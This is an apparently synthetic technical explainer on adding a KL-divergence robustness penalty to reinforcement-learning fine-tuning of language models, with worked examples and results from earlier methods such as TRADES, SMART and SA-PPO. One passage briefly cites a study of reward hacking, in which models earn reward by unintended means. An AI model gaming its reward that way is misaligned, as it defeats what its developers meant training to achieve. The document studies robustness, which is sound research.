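# Penalising divergence between clean and perturbed outputs in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

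## The penalty and the training it is added to

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text in response to a prompt, and the wording of the prompt can determine whether the answer is correct. Suppose one user asks a model, "A shop sells pens in packs of 12. How many pens are there in 7 packs?" and gets the correct answer, 84. Another asks, "Pens come twelve to the pack. If I buy seven packs, how many pens do I have?" and gets 74. The second answer is wrong even though both questions require the same multiplication, which the model can evidently do.

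Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured how often this happens. They gave 13 models factual and mathematical questions from four benchmarks, together with paraphrases that had passed two automatic checks for equal meaning. They switched off random sampling so that any change in the answer came from the wording. Average accuracy usually moved by five percentage points or less, but in the worst cases the majority result across the paraphrases differed from the result on the original wording for 23% of questions. This happened with Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, on the TruthfulQA benchmark, where it scored 16.9% by either count because gains and losses cancelled out. Most of the 13 models are old by now, and the stronger ones were steadier (GPT-4.1 showed a 3% disagreement on school mathematics). However, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*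 (2026) found the same sensitivity in frontier models on multiple-choice tests, with small but visible gaps.

One remedy works during training. Developers often finish a language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives scores for them and shifts towards the answers that scored well. To the quantity that this training minimises, they can add a charge for responding differently to two versions of one prompt:

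minimise  policy loss + λ · D( output on perturbed prompt, output on clean prompt )

The clean prompt is the original input, and the perturbed prompt is a changed version that should receive the same answer. D measures how far apart the model's two outputs are. The robustness penalty is D multiplied by the penalty weight λ, and it is added to the policy loss, which the ordinary training already minimises. A larger λ penalises the same disagreement more heavily, and setting λ to 0 leaves only the ordinary training.

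Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with such a penalty. Their models take images as well as text, and their method, Prompt-Invariant RLVR (PIRL), sets λ to 1.0. They report that changed prompts reduced accuracy by at most 1% on average, compared with about 3% for the same kind of training without their additions. The penalty was only one of these additions.

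### Policy, task reward and update

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and this set of probabilities is the next-token distribution. After the first pens question and the words "The answer is", for instance, the model might put 0.9 on "84" and spread the other 0.1 over everything else. A program draws one token, appends it to the text and asks for the next distribution. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

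π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The model defines a probability distribution over responses given a prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy and is usually written π.

The task reward is the score a response earns. It can come from a reward model, which is a second network that imitates human preferences, or from a program. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a form of RLVR in which each prompt has a reference answer, a verifier returns 1 if the response's final answer matches it and 0 if not, and training maximises the average score. For the pens question, any response ending in 84 earns 1, whatever its reasoning.

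Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so developers like to make several updates to the model's weights from one batch. After the first update, the model in training differs slightly from the one that wrote the responses. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, accounts for this with the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old policy that produced it. PPO multiplies this ratio by an advantage, a number that is positive if the response earned more reward than expected and negative if it earned less. To limit how far a single batch moves the policy, PPO also clips the ratio to a narrow range, say 0.8 to 1.2, and uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped products.

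Suppose a token had probability 0.30 under the old policy and has 0.42 now, a ratio of 1.4. With an advantage of +1, the unclipped and clipped products are 1.4 and 1.2. PPO takes the smaller, 1.2, which stays constant as the probability rises, so there is no incentive to raise it further. With an advantage of −1, the products are −1.4 and −1.2. PPO takes −1.4, which still changes with the probability, so the incentive to lower it back towards 0.30 remains.

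PPO ordinarily relies on another network to estimate what reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the 2024 work of Shao and colleagues on the DeepSeekMath model, does without one. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and grades each against the rest:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of four responses to the pens question are right and two are wrong, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from it, so the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, +1, −1, −1. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but it makes no difference here.) Training then pushes up the probability of every token in a correct response and pushes down the probability of every token in a wrong one. If only one response had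 been right, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and that of each of the others about −0.58, so a correct response gets a stronger push when correct responses are rarer.

If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) stress in *Multi-Task GRPO* that such a prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven update. A robustness penalty does not depend on the spread of rewards, so it can still act on a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, as long as its output distributions on the two wordings differ.

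### KL divergence

The usual choice for D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) · ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

where the sum runs over all outcomes i. In words: draw outcomes from P, and take the average of how much more probable P makes them than Q does, on a logarithmic scale. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it has no upper limit. If P gives some probability to an outcome that Q rules out, the divergence is infinite.

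The order matters. Let the model put 0.9 on "84" after the clean pens question and 0.5 after the reworded one, and treat all other tokens as a single alternative. With the perturbed prompt first, which is the order Tang and colleagues use, the divergence is

0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

With the clean prompt first, it is about 0.37. Both figures are correct, but the two orders penalise different things, so a value of λ that suits one may not suit the other.

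### Three divergences in the same training run

KL terms were common in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning long before anyone used them to compare a model's outputs across different wordings of a prompt. In papers on language models, "the KL penalty" nearly always means something other than the robustness penalty. KL terms are used for three different comparisons.

| Divergence | Prompt | Model weights | Purpose |
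|---|---|---|---|
| To a frozen reference model (the reference penalty) | The same | Current against a fixed earlier model | Limits how far training changes the model overall |
| To the previous policy | The same | Current against those that generated the batch | Keeps each update close to the data behind it |
| Between clean and perturbed prompts (the robustness penalty) | Different | The same | Makes the response depend less on the wording |

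Ramesh and colleagues write the reference penalty into the objective, as the reward minus a weighted divergence from a reference policy, often the model before reinforcement learning. PPO and GRPO keep the policy near its predecessor mostly by clipping, which does not require a divergence term, but some versions add one. The original DeepSeekMath recipe for GRPO penalised divergence from a reference policy. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) instead penalises divergence from the policy that produced the batch, because those experiments trained models from scratch and had no separate reference. Without this penalty, the baseline collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end.

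The terms can also be set independently. *LEEPS* (2026), a method for choosing which prompts to train on, sets the reference penalty to zero. Tang and colleagues do the same but apply their robustness penalty at full weight. A reader who saw only "KL coefficient: 0" in their settings would wrongly conclude that they used no divergence penalty.

Staying close to the reference model does not make a model robust, as the pens example shows. Suppose the reference model already has the flaw and gives "84" a probability of 0.9 for the clean wording and 0.5 for the other. Reinforcement learning on the clean wording raises the 0.9 to 0.95 and leaves the 0.5 unchanged. The divergence from the reference is then about 0.02 nats on the clean prompt and zero on the reworded one, so the reference penalty is very small. But the divergence between the wordings has grown from 0.51 to 0.83 nats, which makes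 the model less consistent than before.

The problem gets worse if the reference penalty also covers the reworded prompt. Repairing the flaw there, by raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.95, would create a divergence of about 0.49 nats from the reference. The reference penalty would therefore discourage a repair that the robustness penalty encourages. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) documents a related effect in a study of reward hacking, where models earn reward by means their designers did not intend. A reference penalty pulls the model back to the base model's mixture of good and bad behaviour, which helps only if that mixture is better than what training would otherwise reach. In one configuration, a strong penalty cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Those experiments did not involve rewording, but the same mechanism applies because a reference penalty preserves the reference model's faults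 as well as its strengths.

### What counts as a perturbation

Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey, sort attacks on text input by the level at which they operate, from single characters through words to whole sentences, and add changes to the numbers that a model computes from the text. For the robustness penalty the relevant perturbations are these:

- Typing errors and untidy formatting. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, insert, drop, swap and replace letters as a hurried typist would, and separately add stray spaces, random capitals and surplus punctuation.
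- Paraphrases, from one synonym to a complete rewrite. Faghih and colleagues also vary the tone, so that the same question arrives formally or casually.
- Changed templates. A template is the fixed text around a question. One in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) opens with an instruction to answer a multiple-choice question using only a letter, and another gives no instruction and ends "The answer is:".
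- Changes to an image, for models that accept one: noise, cropping, rotation, inverted colours.
- Bounded changes to embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a model converts each token before processing it. Tang and colleagues add a small vector to the embeddings of the instruction and cap its length at 10% of their typical size. The result need not correspond to any sentence that a person could type.

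Templates may deserve more attention than they appear to. Liu and Chu found that the template typically changed a model's raw output scores more than the question did, although the largest model they tested had only 4 billion parameters.

All of these perturbations must leave the correct answer unchanged, which is hard to ensure. Inverting the colours of a photograph, for example, is harmless for most questions but can change the answer to one about colour. Tang and colleagues, who use image changes of this kind in their tests, exclude the obvious cases and concede that some risk of altering the answer remains. In training, if a careless paraphrase changed seven packs to seventeen, the penalty would teach the model to keep answering 84 even though that answer was no longer correct.

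### Stability and correctness

Kumar and Mishra describe robustness as the degree to which a model's output stays "stable or correct" under perturbation. Stability and correctness are different properties, and the robustness penalty acts directly only on stability.

A model's results can be stable across different wordings of a question even if it is rarely right. Faghih and colleagues found that on SimpleQA, a benchmark of hard factual questions, Qwen-2.5 7B answered 0.4% of questions correctly, and its result varied with the wording on only 5% of the benchmark. GPT-4.1 answered 38% correctly, and its result varied on 30%. Qwen was more stable because it almost never attempted an answer. In a related test on part of the benchmark, it declined 97% of the time.

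A policy that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a robustness penalty of exactly zero, and so would one that gave the same wrong number to every wording of a question. Correctness therefore has to come from the task reward. Tang and colleagues write that "invariance does not imply optimality", and give as a counterexample a policy that is always wrong in the same way.

The penalty can work against the training it is added to. Faghih and colleagues found many questions that models got wrong in the original wording but right in a paraphrase. Tang and colleagues use the clean prompt as the anchor, which means its output stays fixed during an update while the perturbed prompt's output moves towards it. If the model answers the clean prompt wrongly and the perturbed one correctly, the penalty pulls the correct answer towards the wrong one, and only the task reward pulls the other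 way.

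## Why reward training alone leaves reworded prompts unconstrained

Reinforcement learning scores a model only on its responses to training prompts. If those prompts use five templates, the objective is an average over the five, and a sixth template does not affect it. The model may still handle the sixth template well, because the same weights process every prompt and much of what it learns on one wording carries over to others. But the objective does not reward that carry-over, so training reward does not fall if it fails.

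### Equal training reward, unequal test reward

Tang and colleagues prove a formal version of this point. They show that the training objective cannot determine which of several policies is the right one, and they call this non-identifiability. Their result depends on how a verifier scores a response. The verifier has to find the final answer before checking it, so the template prescribes a format. The reward is the product of a format check and an answer check, each worth 0 or 1, so a correct answer in the wrong format gets 0.

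Suppose every training template for the pens question asks for the final answer in curly braces, and a template that never occurs in training asks for a last line beginning "Answer:". Consider two policies:

- The fixed-format policy writes "{84}" whatever the template requests.
- The template-following policy writes "{84}" when the template requests braces and "Answer: 84" when it requests that line.

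On the training prompts the two policies produce the same responses and earn the maximum reward of 1 every time. More data from the same templates would not separate them, and neither would a better optimiser. Now let the unseen template make up 20% of the test prompts. The template-following policy still averages 1. The fixed-format policy averages 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.8. In general,

difference in test reward ≥ m · (R_max − R_min)

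where m is the unseen template's share of the test prompts and the bracket is the reward range. Here the bound is 0.2 · 1 = 0.2, which the example meets exactly. With rewards running from −1 to 1 it would be 0.4. If several unseen templates request incompatible formats, m is their combined share. The mere existence of endless possible templates does not produce a large gap, because the gap also depends on how often those templates turn up in the test.

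The proof assumes that training omits at least one template, as any real training run does. It also assumes that the class of policies available to training contains both of the policies above, which is plausible for a network with billions of weights. The more restrictive assumption is that the unseen template's format does not overlap with the training formats, and that a response in the wrong format earns the lowest reward. The same response would usually be acceptable for two ordinary paraphrases of the pens question, so the fixed-format policy would lose no reward on them. Both policies also give the right number, and the fixed-format policy fails only on layout. The proposition therefore does not cover a model that answers 84 to one wording and 74 to another.

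A broader version in the same paper does allow wrong answers. It applies to inputs that vary continuously, where any finite training set has probability zero under the test distribution. Infinitely many rules then match the correct answers on the training set but give wrong answers on a set of test inputs with positive probability. Continuous inputs are a better model of images and embeddings than of text, which consists of discrete tokens, so for wording this version is at most an analogy.

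Neither version shows that training selects the brittle policy. The template-following policy is just as good on the training prompts, and Tang and colleagues state that they make no claim about what a particular algorithm learns. They do note that training would select the brittle, fixed-format policy if it favours the simplest of the equally good policies and ignoring the template is simpler than following it. But a pretrained model can usually follow format instructions to some extent before reinforcement learning begins, which favours the template-following policy.

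Tang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the worst case is far from typical. On exam questions from benchmarks they class as in-distribution, a model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 49.5% when tested with one template and 47.7% with five or more. If four of five templates were new and requested new formats, a policy that always answered in the same format would have fallen to about 10%. Tang and colleagues call the 1.8-point decline consistent with their proposition but "not a fitted prediction" of it.

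A robustness penalty can break the tie between the two policies, but which one it favours depends on what D compares. If D compares the answers that the verifier extracts, the penalty favours the template-following policy, which has zero divergence. The fixed-format policy has infinite divergence because the verifier extracts 84 under one template and finds no readable answer under the other. If D compares the raw text, the fixed-format policy incurs no penalty because it writes identical text under both templates, while the template-following policy incurs an infinite penalty for changing its format as the prompt asks.

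Tang and colleagues define their ideal condition on extracted answers but compute the penalty on tokens. They avoid the reversal because their embedding perturbations don't change the requested format, which also means their penalty never compares the two formats in the proposition. The full method handles changes of format separately, by drawing training prompts from a pool of five templates.

### Misleading text beside an image

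In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how reinforcement learning changes the sensitivity of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They made two changes to the input. One was a false caption, such as "This is an image with five chairs" above a picture with a different number, and the other was a false opening to the model's own reasoning, which the model then had to continue. The correct answer stays the same in both cases because the question is about the image, but unlike a paraphrase, the added text supports a wrong answer.

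The content of the added text caused the drop in accuracy. The uninformative caption "This is an image." left accuracy largely unchanged, and a caption stating the correct answer raised it.

Zhao and colleagues first tested five published models that other groups had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. False captions and false openings often reduced accuracy substantially. The researchers also checked whether the probability a model gave the correct option on the clean prompt predicted which questions it would still get right under a false caption. The area under the ROC curve was only about 0.64 to 0.73 across the five models, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Reward training on clean prompts raises that probability, so these scores suggest that such training offers weak protection.

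Four closed models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, lost less accuracy, so training a model to reason does not inevitably cause this kind of sensitivity. The comparison cannot show which part of the closed models' training made them less sensitive.

To follow the effect of training itself, Zhao and colleagues ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. A correct answer in the right format earned 1 and the right format alone earned 0.1. They set the reference penalty to zero and compared three sets of training data:

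- about 47,000 questions on spatial relations and counting;
- the same questions plus 2,100 geometry problems;
- the second set with augmentation, meaning that the training data included altered prompts.

Under augmentation, each spatial or counting question had a 60% chance of appearing unchanged and a 10% chance each of appearing with a false caption, a true caption, a false opening or a true opening. The true hints were meant to stop the model from learning to distrust every hint.

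Even without augmentation, accuracy on clean prompts and on both kinds of misleading prompt rose during training, so reward training alone produced some robustness. But false captions still made accuracy much lower in these runs. With augmentation, accuracy under false captions came close to accuracy on clean prompts.

Augmentation helped less against false openings. The model had also trained on these, and the reward favoured ignoring the false text, but the model still did not do so reliably. This failure differs from the one in Tang and colleagues' proposition, which concerns prompts missing from training. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have a strong tendency to continue whatever reasoning they are given. They also warn that results varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between choices of training data.

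During training, the share of responses whose reasoning led to their final answer, as judged by a separate language model, generally fell, even on clean prompts and even with augmentation. The standard reward ignores the reasoning, so Zhao and colleagues then rewarded correct answers only when the reasoning supported them. This kept the reasoning and answers consistent, but when combined with augmentation, it led the model to learn a shortcut of following the true hints without learning to tell them from false ones.

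### Redrawn diagrams

A change to a diagram can leave a problem intact without suggesting any wrong answer. In *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built MathLens, a benchmark of 926 geometry problems, from formal descriptions of the figures. A program redraws each figure and produces six altered versions that have the same answer as the original. It adds shapes or lines, mirrors or rotates the figure, places a second figure beside it, or renames the points.

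Chung and colleagues compared published models before and after each stage of training, and trained none themselves. One stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. Their consistency rate is the probability that a model gives the same answer to two versions of a problem, whether or not the answer is right. The table gives results for models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in per cent, with gaps in percentage points. The robustness gaps and the averages over altered diagrams are calculated from the accuracies Chung and colleagues published.

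| Further training | Accuracy, redrawn diagram | Accuracy, six altered versions | Robustness gap | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 28.8 | 4.4 | 31.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (VL-Rethinker) | 35.7 | 32.5 | 3.2 | 37.3 |
| Reinforcement learning (ShareVL-R1) | 35.4 | 33.6 | 1.8 | 41.3 |
| Supervised, images and text (R1-OneVision) | 29.8 | 26.6 | 3.2 | 24.0 |
| R1-OneVision after reinforcement learning | 32.0 | 29.0 | 3.0 | 28.5 |
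| Supervised, text only (Revisual-R1) | 39.2 | 36.8 | 2.4 | 41.0 |
| Revisual-R1 after reinforcement learning | 45.8 | 40.6 | 5.2 | 46.9 |

Chung and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised consistency in every open model family they tested. Supervised fine-tuning lowered consistency only when the training examples included images. Vision-R1, which was trained on such examples, fell to 21.1%, but they sampled its responses randomly to stop it from repeating itself, and random sampling alone reduces agreement. Text-only supervised fine-tuning raised consistency to 41.0% in one model and 42.9% in another.

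R1-OneVision after supervised fine-tuning and the model it started from are a real counterpart to the pair of policies in the proposition, although the fine-tuning used imitation rather than reward. On the original textbook diagrams, the fine-tuned model scored 35.4%, slightly above the starting model's 34.7%. On redrawn diagrams of the same problems, it scored 29.8% against 33.2%. Testing only on the original diagrams would therefore have given the wrong ranking for the redrawn ones.

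Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the published models in the comparison differ in training data and settings as well as in training method, so the method alone may not explain the differences in their results. Zhao and colleagues trained their own models from one starting point, so their comparison between datasets is better controlled, although results still vary between seeds.

### Accuracy, gap and agreement

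These results may seem to conflict. Chung and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made models more consistent, but in Tang and colleagues' template tests, models trained with ordinary GRPO nearly always lost more accuracy than the untrained model. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy on misleading prompts rose, but large losses remained.

The inputs differ, which is part of the explanation. Unlike a mirrored triangle, a false caption gives the model a reason to choose a wrong answer. A new template can change the answer format the verifier expects, so a model can fail even when its geometry or arithmetic is correct. Training could improve how a model reads diagrams without making it better at rejecting false captions or following new format instructions.

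Accuracy on perturbed prompts can rise while the robustness gap, the difference between clean and perturbed accuracy, widens. For example, if training raises clean accuracy from 60% to 70% and perturbed accuracy from 40% to 45%, the gap grows from 20 points to 25.

Agreement can change independently of both. In the table, reinforcement learning raised Revisual-R1's consistency from 41.0% to 46.9% while its gap grew from 2.4 to 5.2 points. After supervised fine-tuning, R1-OneVision had a smaller gap than the original model but much lower consistency. Gains and losses on individual problems can cancel out in the gap, as they did for Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, but they still lower agreement.

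These measures differ from the divergence between output distributions that a robustness penalty reduces. In one test, Zhao and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning passage so that the model would answer at once. For Video-R1, one of the five published models, accuracy on a benchmark of spatial and counting questions barely changed, from 72.7% to 73.0%. But the average entropy of its answer tokens, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, rose from 0.15 to 4.13. A robustness penalty applied to that pair of prompts would have discouraged this large change in the output distribution, even though it did not reduce accuracy.

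## Earlier forms of the penalty in classifiers and control

Researchers penalised divergence between outputs on clean and perturbed inputs well before applying the idea to reinforcement learning of language models. One line of work began with image classifiers in 2015 and extended to fine-tuning pretrained language models in 2019. Another began in 2020 with simulated robots and video games, where a policy chooses actions instead of labels. The models were small by current standards, and none of the experiments trained a language model on a task reward.

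### Virtual adversarial training

An image classifier assigns a picture a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". By 2014 researchers knew that a carefully chosen change to the picture, too small for a person to see, could make a classifier switch labels. Their remedy, adversarial training, searches for the small change that most lowers the probability of the correct label, then trains the classifier to give the correct label despite the change.

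Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed the need for a correct label. Their method compares the classifier's output on the changed picture with its own current output on the original, so it can also learn from unlabelled pictures. The fuller account by Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, gives the objective as

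minimise  loss on labelled images + α · average KL( output on clean image ‖ output on perturbed image )

The penalty, weighted by α, measures how far the perturbed output diverges from the clean output. The perturbation is the vector r of length at most ε that maximises this divergence.

The divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the clean image, so its gradient there is also zero and can't be used to find the perturbation r that increases the divergence most. Close to the clean image, the divergence is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where H is a matrix of second derivatives, and the worst direction is the one in which this surface curves most steeply. Miyato and colleagues start from a random direction, move a tiny distance along it, compute the gradient at that point and use the gradient's direction for r.

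In an image of only two pixels, H might have 9 and 1 on its diagonal, meaning that the divergence curves nine times as steeply along the first pixel as along the second. A random starting direction might be (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the worst direction. Multiplying it by H gives (9, 1), which is about 6 degrees from the worst direction. A step of length ε then produces a divergence of about 4.5ε² instead of 2.5ε². In Miyato and colleagues' experiments, one such iteration was enough, and training needed at most three times the usual computation.

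They also ran a version that skipped the search and perturbed each image in a random direction. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the test error was 1.11% without any penalty, 0.84% with random perturbations and 0.64% with the search. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, the figures were 6.67%, 6.30% and 5.81%. These errors are on clean images, because the penalty was mainly meant to help a classifier generalise from limited data, with resistance to attack secondary.

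### TRADES and the price of robustness

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made resistance to attack the main aim. Their method, TRADES, rests on an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

A classifier's robust error is the sum of its natural error and its boundary error. Natural error is the share of images that it mislabels without any perturbation, and ordinary training reduces only this part. Boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that a permitted perturbation can push across a nearby decision boundary. If a classifier mislabels 12 of 100 images, and an attacker can flip 30 of the 88 it labels correctly, its robust error is 42%.

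Zhang, Xing and colleagues show that the two errors can conflict, using a line divided into stripes of width ε whose true labels alternate. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but a shift of ε always reaches a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, and no shift changes its answer, so both its errors are 50%. The conflict arises because the shift changes the true label as well as the input. A paraphrase that preserves the answer leaves the label unchanged, so the example does not prove that a language model must lose accuracy to become robust to paraphrases.

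TRADES turns the identity into a training objective:

minimise  loss on clean image + β · largest D( output on clean image, output on perturbed image )

Zhang, Xing and colleagues write β as 1/λ, so a larger λ in their paper means a weaker penalty. For D they use cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean output. That entropy does not depend on the perturbed image, so the search would find the same image with either measure. The weight update can differ, because cross-entropy also rewards the classifier for being more confident on the clean image unless the clean output is held fixed.

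For each CIFAR-10 image the search works as follows:

1. Add a little random noise, since the gradient at the clean image is zero here too.
2. Compute the gradient of D with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by 0.007 in the direction that increases D.
3. If any pixel has moved more than 0.031 from its original value, on a scale from 0 to 1, bring it back to that limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten rounds, then update the weights to reduce the whole objective.

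The limit of 0.031 is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Adversarial training of this kind typically takes more than ten times as long as normal training.

β decides how much clean accuracy the classifier gives up. The table shows accuracy in per cent at several settings, using a modest network for each dataset.

| β | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
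|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.4 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 99.3 | 94.8 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 3 | 99.2 | 95.6 | 83.8 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 99.2 | 95.7 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

On MNIST, the penalty improves robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The loss is larger on CIFAR-10, where raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 1 increases accuracy under attack by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Raising the weight from 1 to 5 increases accuracy under attack by only 6 more points and lowers clean accuracy by another 5.

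The best-known TRADES figures come from a larger network on CIFAR-10 with β set to 6. It scored 84.92% on clean images and 56.61% under a 20-step attack. With β at 1, it scored 88.64% and 49.14%. The leading earlier defence, which trains directly on attacked images, had reached 87.30% and 47.04%. Ordinary training of the same architecture gave 95.29% on clean images, about ten points higher than TRADES with β at 6. Under a less damaging attack, the network scored higher with β at 1 (84.03%) than with β at 6 (81.24%).

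Zhang, Xing and colleagues also tested an earlier regularisation method that perturbs images with random Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 94.64% on clean images but 0.15% under the 20-step attack. Stability under random noise therefore gave almost no protection against perturbations found by deliberate search.

### Perturbed embeddings in text classifiers

Text cannot be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, but the embeddings of its tokens can. In *SMART*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) perturbed these embeddings to apply the penalty when fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of that period that developers adapted to classification. They trace their penalty to virtual adversarial training and TRADES, and believe they were the first to use it for fine-tuning language models.

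SMART searches for the worst perturbation within a small box around the embeddings, taking one gradient step from a random start. Its robustness penalty measures the change in output with a symmetrised divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P). For the two pens questions, the two directions give 0.51 and 0.37 nats, so the sum is about 0.88 whichever wording comes first. A separate term, similar to the penalty on drift from the previous policy, penalises divergence on the same input between the current model and a running average of its earlier versions.

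Jiang and colleagues removed each term in turn. The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another: MNLI, which has about 393,000 training examples, and RTE, which has about 2,500.

| Training | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5 | 63.5 |
| SMART | 85.6 | 71.2 |
| SMART without the robustness penalty | 84.8 | 70.8 |
| SMART without the penalty on drift | 85.4 | 71.2 |

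On MNLI, the robustness penalty accounts for most of the gain. On RTE, either term alone produces nearly all of the gain, so the large improvement there is not specific to the robustness penalty and may come from any constraint on a large model trained on little data.

Jiang and colleagues tested robustness on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool existing models. After training on ANLI alone, RoBERTa scored 51.9% on the test set with ordinary fine-tuning and 56.9% with SMART. SMART therefore improved accuracy on hard questions, but the result does not measure a robustness gap because the questions are not perturbed copies of easier ones.

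In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) dropped the search. Their method, R3F, adds random noise to the embeddings and penalises the same symmetrised divergence. They aimed to keep fine-tuning from destroying general knowledge the model had acquired in pretraining.

R3F takes considerably less compute than SMART. If a forward pass through the network takes 1 unit of compute, a backward pass takes about 2, so an ordinary training step takes 3. R3F needs one more forward pass, which brings the total to 4. SMART takes at least 6, because each search step adds a forward and a backward pass.

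R3F's random noise did as well as SMART's search on ordinary accuracy, with both methods reaching 91.1% on MNLI using RoBERTa. R3F also needed little enough computation to be used for summarisation, where it was scored with ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with a human one. On Reddit posts, it raised the score of BART, a text-generating model, from 24.19 to 30.31. On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the gain was only 0.22.

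Aghajanyan and colleagues measured task performance, not resistance to attack, so their results do not contradict the failure of random noise in the TRADES experiments. Noise may be enough for a developer who wants steadier fine-tuning, but the R3F results do not show that it protects a model from users who search for wordings that break it.

### An adversary that alters observations

A robot that misreads its position takes a wrong step, which determines where it will be next, whereas a classifier's mistake affects only one label. The standard model for problems where each action affects what comes next is the Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state, the policy chooses an action, and the state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state.

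Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an adversary to this model to define the state-adversarial Markov decision process. The adversary can change what the policy observes, within a permitted set around the true state, but cannot directly alter the state itself. For example, if a car's satellite receiver is off by two metres, the car steers by the false reading, but the error doesn't change the car's actual position.

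An example with three states shows how much harder the problem becomes when an adversary can alter what the policy observes. In each state, one of two actions earns 1 point and the other earns nothing. The correct action is the second in state 1 and the first in states 2 and 3. Future points are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a policy that is always right has a value of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If the adversary can disguise any state as any other, it can show state 1 as state 2, and states 2 and 3 as state 1. The perfect policy then always chooses wrongly and has a value of 0. A policy that ignores its observations and tosses a coin has a value of 50 with or without the adversary.

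Always choosing the first action has a value of 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1. No policy is best from every state, so an optimal policy may not exist under the strongest adversary. The coin-tossing policy would incur no robustness penalty, because its action probabilities never change, but it loses half the reward. As in the striped example, invariance hurts performance here because the perturbation hides information that the policy needs.

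Zhang, Chen and colleagues justify a robustness penalty with an upper bound on the reward an adversary can remove, which shrinks as the policy's action distributions on true and altered observations come closer together. They then add the penalty to PPO and call the method SA-PPO. Their robots choose continuous actions, such as the force at a joint, from a bell curve whose centre depends on the observation and whose width does not. For two such curves the KL divergence has a simple form. With a single joint it is

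KL = (difference between the centres)² / (2 · width²)

where the width is the standard deviation. If an altered observation moves the centre by 0.2 and the width is 0.5, the divergence is 0.04 / 0.5 = 0.08 nats. With a width of 0.1 it is 2 nats, so the same shift costs a more decisive policy 25 times as much.

SA-PPO finds the largest such divergence around each state that the robot visited, then multiplies the sum of these values by a weight. One version searches with noisy gradient steps, again because the gradient is zero at the true observation. Another uses convex relaxation to compute an upper limit on the divergence that holds for every permitted perturbation. The table compares PPO with the gradient version of SA-PPO on three simulated walking robots. Each figure is the average reward over 50 runs of one trained policy, and "attacked" means under whichever of five attacks reduced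 the reward most.

| Robot | PPO, no attack | PPO, attacked | SA-PPO, no attack | SA-PPO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

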